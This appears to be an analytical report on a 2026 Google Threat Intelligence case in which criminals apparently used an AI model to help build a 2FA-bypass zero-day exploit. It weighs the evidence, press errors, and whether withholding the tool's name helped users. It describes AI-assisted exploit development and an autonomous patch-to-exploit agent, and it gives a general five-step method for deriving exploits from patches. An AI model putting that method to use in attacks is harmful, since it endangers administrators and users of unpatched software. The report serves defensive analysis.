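| Whom did they plan to attack? | The May report: many installations at once | Intended victims and their number |
| When did this happen? | The New York Times: Google found the flaw "within the past few months" | Every date except that of publication |
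| How did Google find the exploit? | The May report: through "proactive counter discovery" | Where the code came from, what the criminals' other exploits did |
| Did the exploit work? | SiliconANGLE: errors in how the criminals implemented it probably interfered | What the errors were, any test results |
| What did AI do? | The May report: a model supported "discovery and weaponization" | The full script, any prompts, further signs of AI use |
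| Which model was it? | O'Brien: most likely neither Gemini nor Mythos | The model's name, how Google ruled out those two |
| Whom did Google alert? | O'Brien: the vendor and law enforcement | Which agency, and when |

### The criminals

GTIG apparently knows who the criminals are, since it says they have a "strong record". The Hacker News calls them an "unknown threat actor", but probably means only that Google didn't name them. CyberScoop takes Hultquist's remark to mean that people who work in security would recognize the group, and reports that the motive was money.

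The description still fits many groups. Cl0p would match it because of its MOVEit and GoAnywhere attacks, but other extortion groups would too, and Google has published nothing that would let an outsider tell them apart.

GTIG also gave the criminals no tracking label, though one would have helped analysts at other companies connect the case with other attacks by the same people. GTIG often uses the letters UNC and a number for attackers it has not yet identified. The May report uses such labels for several Chinese groups and lists TeamPCP, which hid password-stealing code in software packages, as UNC6780. The report also gives no name for a suspected Chinese group that attacked a Japanese technology firm.

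Google told O'Brien that it had no evidence linking the attackers to an adversarial government, which does not rule out a link. Still, a mass attack is more typical of criminals than of spies.

The May report does not make clear whether the criminals were one group or several, but Google's other statements suggest one. The short accompanying announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, mentions a single attacker, and Hultquist spoke of one actor in his comments to Help Net Security.

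The report's mention of actors "partnering" would still fit if one group wrote the exploit and others joined to supply passwords or extort the victims. Criminals often divide work this way. GTIG may also have been careless with the singular and plural. The difference matters because if several groups were partners, more people probably had a copy of the exploit.

### The tool and the flaw

The May report calls the affected tool a "system administration tool" in its main text and, slightly more narrowly, a "server administration tool" in an appendix table. It also places the flaw in the tool's own rules for enforcing 2FA, which seems to exclude programs that leave the whole login to a separate service.

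These details explain what kind of mistake the developer made, but they give administrators little to act on. An administrator who runs three such tools can't look up which of them had the flaw or which version fixed it. Google also gave no figures for how widely the "popular" tool is used.

Google was more open about other software in the same report, though those cases were not close parallels. It said a Chinese group had looked for flaws in products from TP-Link, a maker of internet routers, but did not report that the group had found any. It also named LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models, as one of the projects TeamPCP had compromised, but TeamPCP had already publicly claimed responsibility for its attacks.

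According to The New York Times, Google did not say whom the criminals were targeting. The criminals may not have had a list of victims, since they could have attacked any installation for which they had a working password.

### How GTIG found the exploit

Google's closest explanation of how it got the exploit is the phrase "proactive counter discovery", which the May report doesn't define. The phrase suggests that GTIG's analysts went looking for the criminals' tools rather than learning of them from a victim, but they could also have found the exploit by chance during another investigation.

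GTIG analyzed several exploits but describes only the script for the affected tool. The others may have been later steps in the same attack, or may have targeted different programs through already known flaws. If they targeted other programs, a patch for the affected tool would have stopped only part of the campaign.

Security companies often publish technical traces of an attack, such as digital fingerprints of the malicious files or the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that other companies can search their own records for them. The appendix to the May report has no such traces from this case, only a list of attack techniques, so other security companies can't use the report to check whether the script ever turned up on a customer's network.

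### The signs of AI in the code

GTIG's published evidence of AI use is mostly about the style of the criminals' code. According to the May report, the script has many tutorial-like docstrings, which are explanatory notes attached to parts of a Python program. It also has detailed help menus, a neat block of code for coloring text on the screen in a format typical of programming textbooks, and an invented severity score on the CVSS scale, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Joyce, the former National Security Agency official who saw the findings early, told The New York Times that it can be hard to know whether a person or a machine wrote code, but he called Google's clues "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene". Hultquist told the newspaper that Google had other indicators that AI wrote the code, but declined to discuss them.

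The severity score is probably the best single clue that an AI model helped write the script. Software makers and vulnerability catalogs normally publish a score after someone reports a flaw, but nobody had reported this one, so it had no official score. A person could have worked one out with a public calculator, but would have had little reason to put it in a script meant for criminal use. An AI model trained on thousands of published exploits could easily have added one because such scripts often include a score. GTIG has not published the number or explained how it knew that the score was invented.

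The other clues are weaker on their own. Some programmers write careful notes and help menus out of habit, and a criminal who planned to share the script with partners would have had a reason to explain how it worked. The clues are more convincing together. GTIG also bases its judgment on "these exploits", although all its examples come from one script.

The public evidence in the May case consists only of code that a model appears to have written. GTIG had more direct evidence in a later case, which it described in November 2026. Its analysts had found a server with AI agents that turned patches into exploits. Help Net Security reports that the agents were connected to several AI models, and that a comment in a configuration file labeled the access keys for those models "for auto-exploitation".

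### Did AI find the flaw?

The May report says AI supported both the "discovery and weaponization" of the flaw, which means finding it and turning it into a usable exploit. However, CyberScoop, which interviewed Hultquist, reports that GTIG was fairly confident the group had used AI meaningfully throughout the process but had not yet determined whether AI discovered the flaw.

Both statements could be true, because AI can "support" a discovery without making it. For example, a criminal might have asked a model to explain how the tool's login code worked and then spotted the mistake without further help.

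Other parts of the May report are less careful. The caption under the picture of the code says the criminals used AI "to identify and exploit" the flaw, and the appendix lists identifying the flaw as an example of AI-assisted research. Several news outlets repeated this stronger claim. The Straits Times' *Hackers used AI to build zero-day attack, say Google researchers* reports that the group used an AI model to find the flaw. Axios writes, slightly more cautiously, that the model "appeared to identify" it.

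GTIG's argument that AI played a part in the discovery depends on the kind of flaw. Two older types of automated tool are poorly suited to finding flaws like this one. Fuzzers feed a program large amounts of odd input to make it crash, but this flaw doesn't cause a crash. Static analysis tools scan code for known dangerous patterns, such as user input reaching a database without a check, but here each line looks correct. The mistake appears only when someone compares what the developer wanted (a second proof from every user) with the exception the developer wrote. GTIG argues that the most advanced AI models are increasingly good at this kind of comparison.

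This makes it plausible that AI found the mistake, but it rules out only the older tools. People also find such mistakes by reading code, and did so long before AI models could. GTIG concedes that models struggle with the complicated permission rules of large business systems.

The script's style also doesn't show whether AI found the flaw. A criminal who found the flaw by hand, or bought it from someone else, could have asked a chatbot to write the script, and the result would have had the same tutorial-like notes. As The New York Times describes them, the indicators that Hultquist would not discuss also concern who wrote the code. The public evidence that AI helped write the exploit is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw.

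People probably directed the work. In September 2026, GTIG wrote that it had not yet seen hackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). That statement doesn't strictly cover the May campaign, which by Google's account never reached its targets. But GTIG didn't report the first case of hackers automating both discovery and exploitation without human involvement until November, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). If GTIG had thought AI did everything in the May case, it would presumably have called that case the first.

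### Which model the criminals used

In its May report, Google says it does not believe the model was Gemini, but it does not rule out any others. It said the same of Mythos in comments to the press, though outlets differ on how confident it was. O'Brien writes that the model was "most likely" neither of the two, while CyberScoop writes that Google was confident of this.

Google has not explained how it ruled out Gemini or Anthropic's Mythos. It could have searched its own Gemini records for requests that match the exploit, but it would not normally have such records for Mythos. It may have ruled out Mythos because of the model's restricted release or the date of the exploit.

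The Straits Times reports that Google "declined to name" the model. This could mean that Google knows which model it was, or that it does not know. GTIG has named competitors' models in other cases. Its September report describes a Chinese espionage group that used Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex to write exploits, according to Help Net Security. This makes it somewhat more likely that GTIG did not know which model the criminals in the May case had used.

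It may never be possible to tell from the code alone which model the criminals used, because many models write tidy Python with long explanations. If the criminals downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on their own computers, no AI company would have a record of their requests.

### The missing word "likely"

*Google: Criminal hackers used AI to find, weaponize software flaw* (Pan, 2026) and *Google Alarmed by Formidable AI-Powered Zero-Day Cyberattack* (Landymore) include the word "likely" when quoting GTIG's claim about AI use, as did The New York Times and Mint. By 6 June 2026, Google's web page no longer contained the word.

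It is more likely that Google edited the page than that reporters quoted an early draft. The phrase "likely leveraged" also appears in traeai's *GTIG AI 威胁追踪器*, a repost of the report on a Chinese-language website. The repost includes the report's captions and the web addresses of Google's images, so traeai almost certainly copied it from the published page. If Google did edit the page, it removed "likely" between 11 May and 6 June. The June copy has no correction notice.

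The edit strengthens the claim from confidence that AI use was likely to confidence that it happened. Google may have obtained better evidence between the two versions, but it has not published any. The edit may also have been stylistic, because "high confidence" and "likely" are awkward together. Or it may have made the text consistent with the report's heading and picture caption, which had stated AI use as a fact from the start. Both versions cite the same clues, and the edit does not make them more convincing.

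### Common misreadings

Landymore's article begins by wrongly describing a major flaw in Google's own software. Further down, the same article describes the affected product as an unnamed open-source tool, and O'Brien states that the vulnerability was "another company's".

Google alerted the developer of the affected administration program, but NDTV Profit reports that it alerted "the AI tool's developer". The confusion is understandable because stories about the case use the word "tool" for the administration program, the exploit and the AI model. The error matters because it implies that an AI company stopped the attack, perhaps by closing the criminals' account.

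A third error concerns OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents that users can extend with add-ons called skills. GoLocalProv's *Google says it likely thwarted effort by hacker group to use AI* presents the findings as a sign that hackers use tools "like OpenClaw" to exploit software flaws. NDTV Profit puts OpenClaw in a heading directly below its account of the case. Neither outlet states that the criminals used OpenClaw, but a reader could easily get that impression. The May report mentions the program only in other passages, including one about Chinese and North Korean hackers who experimented with it in vulnerability research and one about malicious skills that criminals had distributed to its users.

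The May report's opening summary may have caused a similar mix-up about the attackers. It describes the zero-day case and, in the next sentence, Chinese and North Korean interest in using AI to find flaws. An AI-written summary on traeai merges the two and suggests that Chinese and North Korean hackers may have developed the exploit, which Google has attributed only to criminals.

Smaller errors in the press coverage make the technical facts hard to follow. Mint writes that hackers used AI to "develop" a vulnerability, but the vulnerability was already in the tool, and the criminals developed an exploit for it. CyberScoop writes that the defect "impacted a Python script". The script was the criminals' own program, and the affected tool may be written in any language.

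### No public name as of December 2026

As of 6 December 2026, neither Google nor the press appears to have named the affected tool or the criminals. Google has published two more reports on hackers' use of AI since May, one in September and one in November. Google Threat Intelligence Group opens the September report by referring back to the May one, but Help Net Security's detailed account of it names neither the tool nor the criminals, and neither do Help Net Security's and Otto's accounts of the November report.

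The November report describes the Russian-speaking hackers behind the automated patch-to-exploit system but does not name them. Neither account connects them with the criminals in the May case.

The vendor may already have published the fix without mentioning Google or the planned attack, much as SQLite's developers did in 2025. If so, anyone can read about the fix and perhaps look up its CVE identifier, but they can't easily tell that it belongs to this case.

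## Did withholding the tool's name protect its users?

Withholding the name probably protected the tool's users until the patch came out, and perhaps for a few weeks after that. Since then it has probably done them more harm than good. Attackers can learn about a flaw in an open-source program by reading the fix, while most administrators need someone to tell them which program to update. Outsiders can't measure either effect without knowing what the tool is, how many people use it and how quickly they updated.

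### Google's reasons for secrecy

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report gives no reason for leaving out the tool's name. The closest thing to a public explanation is a LinkedIn post that Hultquist wrote the same day. In it, according to *Google warns* (Urosevic, 2026), he argued that the details of the case matter less than "the evidence that the era of adversary use is here", meaning hackers' use of AI. He thought other zero-days developed with AI probably existed already.

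This makes sense for readers who want to know what hackers can do with AI, but for someone who runs the affected tool, the name is the most important detail. Outsiders also can't fully check the evidence for Hultquist's argument without the details.

Any other reasons have to be inferred. The most obvious is that publishing the name would have helped other attackers find unpatched installations. SiliconANGLE reported on 11 May that a patch was available, but if it had come out only days earlier, most installations may still have been vulnerable. New attackers would have needed valid passwords, as the original criminals did, but they could have bought them. Project Zero similarly waits 30 days after a fix before publishing a flaw's technical details, to give users time to install it, but it doesn't keep the product's name secret in the meantime.

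Google may also have wanted to protect its sources. If GTIG found the script on a particular server, for example, the date of the discovery could help the criminals work out which one. That is a good reason to withhold dates and methods, but a weaker reason to withhold the tool's name. The criminals already know which program they planned to attack, and they could recognize their own script from the picture in the May report.

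The vendor may have asked Google not to name it, to avoid bad publicity or to give users more time. Police may have wanted silence during an investigation, or a Mandiant client may have had a right to confidentiality. Google has not said that any of this happened.

### What the secrecy cost administrators

Uganda's national computer emergency response team (CERT.UG) issued an alert about a product it could not name. *First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* rates the severity as high and lists the product as an open-source, web-based administration tool, "Vendor Unspecified". It advises organizations to install all available patches for such tools immediately, take the login pages off the public internet, restrict access, and watch for repeated failed 2FA attempts followed by a successful login.

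This is sensible advice, but an organization with five such tools has to treat all five as urgent. In September 2026, according to Help Net Security, GTIG itself urged organizations to move from "unprioritized mass-patching" to "threat-intelligence-driven triage", which means first fixing the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. Administrators could not do this for the affected tool because Google had withheld the information they needed.

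CISA recommends prioritizing flaws in its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. ENTER.CO's *Ataques con agentes de IA* explains that a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to be listed. If the flaw in the May case has no identifier, CISA can't list it. Even with an identifier, the flaw might not qualify, because Google describes only a planned attack.

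Administrators also could not check whether the criminals had already broken in. With the tool's name and a description of the traces the script leaves, an administrator could have searched old login records. The warning sign that CERT.UG suggests, repeated failures followed by a success, is a poor substitute because it is typical of someone guessing codes, and an exploit that skips the second check may cause no failures. A better sign would be a login to a 2FA-protected account with no record of the second check, if the tool records that.

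Without the tool's name, researchers also cannot read the old code, confirm that the hard-coded exception existed, test whether AI models can find it, or count the exposed installations.

How much withholding the name mattered depends on what the vendor published. If it issued a clear security notice, administrators who follow its announcements knew to update, and attackers knew where to look. Google's secrecy then hid only the fact that criminals had already built an exploit. If the vendor fixed the flaw quietly, almost nobody would have known about it except people who read code changes.

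Administrators could still protect themselves without the name. IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) recommends reducing the number of systems that are reachable from the internet, keeping a better inventory, patching faster, and improving detection and recovery. For this case, an administrator could:

- list every web-based administration tool the organization runs, including forgotten ones
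- update each to its newest version, which should contain the fix if the tool still gets updates
- allow logins only from the organization's own network
- replace any passwords that may have leaked, since the exploit needs a valid one
- read the release notes from the months before 11 May for changes to 2FA

Restricting logins is the most useful of these steps because it also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. But a large company might need weeks to take all these steps for every tool, when it could have taken them for one tool in an afternoon.

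### How attackers learn from a patch

A patch has to change the faulty part of a program, so it shows where the fault was. Patch comparison takes advantage of this in five steps:

1. The attacker gets the last version of the program before the patch and the first version after it.
2. A comparison program lists every line that differs between the two.
3. The attacker sets aside changes unrelated to security, such as new features or corrected spelling.
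4. The attacker works out from the remaining lines what the old version allowed. In the online shop example, the patch adds a check that the customer owns the order, so the old version must have shown orders to anyone.
5. The attacker writes an exploit, tests it on a private copy of the old version and looks for installations that still run that version.

The second step can be difficult with commercial software, because the maker often distributes only machine code, which the attacker first has to turn back into something readable. Open-source projects publish their changes, often with a comment by the developer, which makes this step easy. An experienced programmer would quickly recognize a change that removed or narrowed an exception to the 2FA rule.

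The May report made the search easier by describing the kind of program and the kind of mistake. An attacker could list the popular open-source administration tools that have their own 2FA and check recent changes to their login code. Administrators could do the same, but each would have to repeat the work, while one attacker could do it once and sell the result.

Still, the search may be harder than it looks, since nobody seems to have published the answer in almost seven months. Perhaps many projects change their login code often. People may also have found the answer and kept it to themselves, which both responsible researchers and criminals would have reason to do.

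### AI and the race to patch

Comparing patches used to take a lot of skilled labor, which gave users extra time to update. AI models are well suited to the work. The Hindustan Times, summarizing Google's explanation, writes that finding a zero-day may mean searching a whole program, while a model looking for an n-day mainly has to read two versions of the code and the maker's notes.

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on exploit_agent, a system that turned patches into exploits without human involvement. The system ran around the clock and attacked sites that were still using unpatched software. According to Help Net Security, its server also held stolen data, scripts for guessing passwords, and scripts for installing webshells, which are hidden back doors on web servers. Another script removed webshells left by rival attackers. The operator seemed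 most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, considers this a major step beyond the May case, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*.

Nothing public indicates that exploit_agent attacked the tool in the May case. But systems like it make withholding a tool's name less effective. A human attacker can use the name to decide which patch is worth reading, but an automated system can read every patch for every popular web application.

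The technique has limits. The label "pilot" in the server's configuration file suggests an early trial, and the public accounts don't give the number of sites that exploit_agent broke into. The Hindustan Times reports that attackers' AI models have invented details and even targets. After a major patch in October, people posted hundreds of exploits that did not work, most of them probably written with AI.

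Google Threat Intelligence Group's (GTIG's) figures on exploited vulnerabilities also suggest that attackers are making more use of patches. The figures come from its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. The table's monthly figures for all exploited vulnerabilities are calculated from GTIG's totals, and subtracting its zero-day averages gives the n-day figures.

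| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities, total | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| N-days per month (calculated) | 2.6 | 6.6 |

Exploited n-days increased about two and a half times, and exploited zero-days by a little over a third. N-days account for about four of the seven additional vulnerabilities a month, which fits GTIG's conclusion that they caused most of the growth. That is a small majority, though, and zero-days still make up more than half of the total.

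August raised the 2026 zero-day average a lot. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 exploited zero-days in that month. Without August, the 2026 average would be 9.4 a month, not much above 2025's. According to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), GTIG warns that monthly counts this small can shift with a single campaign or with vendors' release schedules.

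The figures don't prove that AI caused the increase. The Record quotes GTIG as saying only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on patches than to discover new zero-days. By November, Hultquist had also shifted his emphasis. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, he says attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale.

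Recent cases show how little time users may have to fix a flaw after its disclosure. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and GTIG counted five more groups of attackers within seven days. In August, security researchers used AI to build working attacks on two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, within a day of their disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, a security company saw one attacker targeting hundreds of organizations. India's computer emergency response team has asked organizations to fix exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible.

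These cases support arguments both for and against withholding the tool's name. Publishing a flaw can lead to attacks within days, so naming the tool before most users had the patch could have been dangerous. But a public fix can also lead to attacks, and administrators who don't know that an update is urgent are unlikely to install it within 12 hours.

### When Google does name the product

In the 2025 SQLite case, Google named the program after its developers had released a fix, and BetaNews' *Google launches new AI security initiatives* (2025) also gives the flaw's CVE identifier. If naming SQLite didn't endanger Google's sources, naming the affected tool in the May 2026 case might not have either, unless the sources were more sensitive.

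Google's Project Zero names products before a fix exists. It began a trial called Reporting Transparency on 29 July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the name of the vendor or open-source project, the product, the date of the report and the date its 90-day deadline expires. It withholds the technical details.

Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, explains that one company's fix often has to pass through another company's product before it reaches users. A flaw in a shared component is fixed for users only once they install an update containing the repair. Early notice lets the companies in between ask for the fix and prepare their own updates.

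The trial was still running more than a year later. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws in Apple's macOS frameworks that the team had reported four days earlier, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Attackers could therefore learn, months before the deadline, that Apple had received a report of a new flaw and roughly where it was.

SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* reports that Project Zero's new policy should have no effect on the exploitation of new flaws. But *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, expresses "mixed feelings" about the change.

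The danger in naming a product depends partly on its size. Apple's frameworks contain so much code that a name alone gives an attacker little to work with. A single administration tool is much smaller, and "2FA bypass" points to one part of it. An attacker benefits most from having both the product's name and a description of the flaw. Project Zero publishes the name without the description, and GTIG did the opposite in the May case.

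Administrators mainly need the tool's name. On 11 May, Google could have named the product and its fixed version without describing the flaw. That would have helped users more, but it would have weakened the May report, because GTIG's argument that AI helped find the flaw depends on what kind of flaw it was.

### PHP2Shell: when the name leaked

An accidental leak in October 2026 showed what can happen when a product's name comes out before the patch. The product was PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language is known. In August, researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, had found two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a server without a password. PHP's developers prepared a fix under an embargo, an agreement among everyone who knows about a flaw to keep it secret until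 a set date.

On 20 October, a day before the patch, a user of the forum Hacker News (not the news site The Hacker News) broke the embargo. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that the post gave the CVE identifiers, the affected versions and an exaggerated severity score. The user later apologized and claimed not to have known about the embargo. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the user's contact and the contact's source had both said there was no embargo. Other leaks were already circulating, and the software company Chainguard released its version of the fix more than six hours early.

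Someone may have known even before the leak. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* describes an attempt that Amazon recorded on 17 October on one of the decoy servers it runs to observe attackers. Amazon does not know how the attacker got the information.

The leak helped defenders in one way, by letting Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the European Union's computer emergency response team name PHP in warnings before the patch was out. Uganda's team could not name the tool in the May case. The EU team told organizations to prepare to patch immediately and to consider disconnecting systems they could not patch. French public administrations and the University of Vienna were among those that took websites offline.

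Disclosure helped attackers too. Amazon saw several exploits from about 2 a.m. GMT on 21 October, 12 hours before the scheduled release. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, reported thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. On the most cautious reading of those round numbers, the hourly rate rose at least 13-fold once the patch and the official notice were out. So the planned disclosure seems to have attracted far more attacks than the leak.

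Most of the attacks apparently failed. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins about three weeks later, mainly on Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains that an attacker needed to know the exact version and build of PHP to take control of a server. An easier exploit could have done much more damage in those 12 hours, so the small number of break-ins doesn't show that the leak was harmless. The flaw in the May case may have been easier to exploit once an attacker had a password, because it was a mistake in the program's logic.

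The PHP case also shows that naming the affected software doesn't solve every problem. Many teams struggled to confirm that they were safe after patching because their servers reported unreliable version numbers. About 73% of PHP installations ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported, and older versions got no official fix. Their owners could disconnect or replace the software, but only because they knew which software was affected.

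Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, a blog post by a company that delivers and protects websites, draws the opposite lesson from the leak. It argues that embargoes give makers time to write a fix and let other companies have protections ready when it appears. It also argues that when security companies race to publish first, customers without advance notice are left exposed for hours. Akamai approves of one company that confirmed the leak but withheld the technical details, and criticizes a researcher who published a working attack before the fix was out.

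Akamai's argument convincingly supports Google's silence before a patch existed, but it doesn't justify the later silence, because the affected tool already had a patch when GTIG published the May report.

### When secrecy stops helping

Publishing a tool's name gets more administrators to install the patch, but it may also make an attack on the remaining installations more likely. In the invented example, the exploit still added 400 installations if 60% of owners had patched, and 100 if 90% had. If publishing the name raised the share from 60% to 90%, it would reduce the expected number of break-ins unless it made an attack at least four times as likely.

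More generally, let r₀ be the share of installations that remain unpatched if the name is withheld and a₀ the chance of an attack, and let r₁ and a₁ be the same quantities if the name is published. Publishing the name helps when a₁ × r₁ is smaller than a₀ × r₀. In the example, publishing must help if a₀ is above 25%, because a₁ cannot exceed 100%. This simple model assumes a single attack that reaches every unpatched installation.

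Before a patch exists, both shares are 100%, so naming the program can only increase the danger unless administrators can disconnect it or restrict who can reach it, as many did with PHP. Doing so is easier for an internal administration page than for a public website, but it only helps if administrators act before attackers do.

Just after the patch, whether withholding the tool's name protects users depends on how quickly administrators react. A short delay in naming it makes sense if many installations update automatically, since the number of vulnerable ones then falls without publicity. It makes less sense if people update the tool by hand, because they may wait months unless someone tells them that criminals have already built an exploit.

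The advantage of secrecy shrinks over time, because the owners who update regularly have done so and attackers have had time to compare the old and new versions. If an attack is equally likely with and without the name, publishing it prevents three-quarters of the expected break-ins in the example. Systems like exploit_agent shorten the time before secrecy stops reducing attacks, because they can find the flaw without a hint from Google.

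By 6 December 2026, the patch had existed for at least 209 days, about seven times the 30 days that Project Zero waits after a patch before publishing full technical details. Owners who still had not installed it probably paid little attention to the vendor's notices, and a public warning that named the tool might have reached some of them. A police investigation or a promise to the vendor could still justify withholding the name, but Google has not cited either.

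## How strong is the evidence that Google prevented the attack?

The public evidence makes it likely that the flaw was real and that the vendor fixed it. The evidence that an attack would otherwise have happened is much weaker, and nearly all of it comes from Google. Google used the phrase "may have prevented" in its report, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

### The competing wordings

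Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) writes that its discovery "may have prevented" the use of the exploit. Taken literally, this leaves open whether the criminals would have attacked at all. In its shorter announcement, Google instead says it may have prevented the wide-scale attack, which would still be true if the criminals had already tried the exploit on a few servers.

GTIG's May report says this was the first time it had seen an attacker "using" a zero-day exploit developed with AI, which suggests that the attackers had already used it. But the next sentence says GTIG may have prevented the exploit's use, so GTIG probably meant "using" loosely, to include having an exploit and preparing to use it. The Hacker News took the word literally and reported use "in the wild", which means against real targets. The New York Times wrote that the group had "attempted to launch" the attack,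 which also implies more than planning. Google has not mentioned any early targets.

News agencies used firmer language. Vicens and Tabahriti wrote for Reuters that the planned attack "was blocked". The table shows the literal meaning of some of these wordings.

| Wording | Source | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "may have prevented its use" | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Prevention is possible, but perhaps no attack was coming |
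| "using a zero-day exploit" | Google Threat Intelligence Group | The criminals had already run the exploit against someone |
| Disrupted before it caused any damage | O'Brien | The operation may have begun, but it harmed nobody |
| "likely thwarted" | GoLocalProv, carrying a CNBC story | Google probably prevented the attack |
| "stopped the attack before it started" | The Next Web | No attack began, and one would have begun without Google |

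Some outlets made claims of different strength in the same article. Mint reported in its headline that Google had intercepted "a massive cyberattack", but wrote in its first sentence only that Google may have prevented one.

Reporters were not solely responsible for the firmer versions. O'Brien attributes the statement about damage to Google, so either Google made a stronger claim in conversation than in writing or someone dropped a qualification before publication. The statement is also hard to verify. To know that nobody suffered damage, Google would have needed to watch the criminals closely or check a very large number of installations.

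The May report's caution about the administration tool looks deliberate. GTIG uses "planned" and "may have" for that case, but its language is firmer in a passage that almost certainly refers to the 2025 SQLite flaw. There it writes that attackers were "imminently" going to use a flaw and that GTIG "was able to cut off" the threat.

### Four conditions for prevention

Google prevented the attack only if all four statements in the table are true. The grades are judgments about the public evidence, and Google may have better evidence that it has not published.

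| Condition | Main public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The group had a working exploit | GTIG's analysis of the script, reports of a patch | Good for the flaw, moderate for the script |
| It was ready and willing to launch | The group's record, Google's account of its planning | Moderate for willing, weak for ready |
| The patch arrived and owners installed it in time | Google's statements about the timing | Moderate for arrival, none for installation |
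| The attack would have gone ahead without Google | Inference from the group's record | Weak |

### Did the exploit work?

The flaw probably existed, since GTIG explains what caused it and a vendor would have had little reason to patch it otherwise. It is less certain that the criminals' script could exploit the flaw reliably. GTIG writes that the script "enables" a user to get past 2FA but has not published any test results.

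SiliconANGLE reported on 11 May that errors in the criminals' implementation "likely interfered with successful use", although its headline calls the exploit "working". Neither the May report nor the article in The Hacker News, which received the report directly from Google, mentions such errors.

SiliconANGLE gives no source for the claim, which may have come from Google's press material. The same article quotes Hultquist as saying that the AI vulnerability race has "already begun". That remark is not in the May report either, and Axios attributes it to a statement, so Google evidently gave reporters more than the report. A reporter may instead have misunderstood something. GTIG describes only one mistake in the script, an invented severity score, which would not normally stop the script from running.

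The claim became stronger as it spread. SiliconANGLE attributed the errors to the criminals' implementation, which could include how they set up the campaign. Notebookcheck's *Google identifies first AI-developed zero-day exploit* places the errors in the exploit itself and concludes that they saved many potential victims. It also quotes The Register, a technology news site, calling this "the clumsy early phase". Notebookcheck offers no evidence of its own for the errors or their effect.

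Errors in the script, if there were any, are on their own a weak explanation for the absence of an attack, unless Google found the script before the criminals had finished testing it. The criminals could have installed the open-source tool on their own machine and tested the script there. They would easily have noticed an error that made it fail everywhere, and could then have asked an AI model to fix it. An error that appeared only on some versions or settings would have been harder to catch, but it would only have made the attack smaller.

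The word "interfered" could also mean the criminals had tried the script on real targets and failed. In that case, GTIG's word "using" would be literally correct, and the vendor's patch would have stopped further attempts.

### Were the criminals ready to attack?

The evidence that the criminals were willing to carry out the attack is fairly good. Hultquist told CyberScoop that the group had a record of mass exploitation, and GTIG writes that it "observed" the criminals partnering to plan the operation. That verb suggests that GTIG saw some of the planning, perhaps in messages between the partners, rather than only inferring it from the script. SecurityWeek writes more cautiously that mass exploitation "appeared to be" the plan.

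To be ready, the group also needed working passwords, a list of installations to attack and some way to make money from the break-ins. Google has published nothing about these. CyberScoop calls the threat "imminent", but it does not present the word as a quotation, and GTIG does not use it for this case.

A shortage of passwords would be a good explanation for why a group with an unpatched flaw had not yet used it. The criminals could have started with a few dozen logins, but that would hardly have been a mass attack, and it would have risked revealing the flaw before they had more. However, GTIG analyzed several exploits from the campaign and described only one. If another was meant to steal logins, needing passwords would have been much less of an obstacle.

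The group may also have chosen to wait. Someone else could have found and reported the flaw in the meantime, so any long delay needs an explanation. The criminals could have been waiting for a partner or a convenient date. Cl0p, for example, began its MOVEit attack on the Saturday of a US holiday weekend, when fewer staff are at work. Or Google may have found the script soon after the criminals wrote it, in which case there was no real delay. Google has not said how old the script was.

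Even if the criminals delayed their attack, a patch released while they were waiting could still have prevented it. The delay would undermine Google's claim only if the criminals would have given up anyway, or if someone else would have reported the flaw before they were ready.

### Did the patch come in time?

The New York Times and The Spokesman-Review both report that the fix came before the criminals could do damage. The Spokesman-Review attributes this to the May report, but that report does not mention a fix. The information probably came from the Google spokesperson whom the newspaper cites elsewhere. Neither newspaper quotes the vendor.

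There is no public evidence about how many owners installed the patch.

After the patch came out, the criminals presumably still had their script and any passwords they had collected. Some installations would have remained vulnerable, but fewer each day. A group that was ready and willing would therefore have had a strong reason to attack immediately. No such attack is publicly known, and there are several possible explanations:

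- Most owners updated quickly, so there was little left to attack.
- The group noticed the patch, suspected that investigators were watching and gave up.
- The group had too few passwords, or its script did not work well enough.
- The group did attack, but nobody connected the break-ins with this case.

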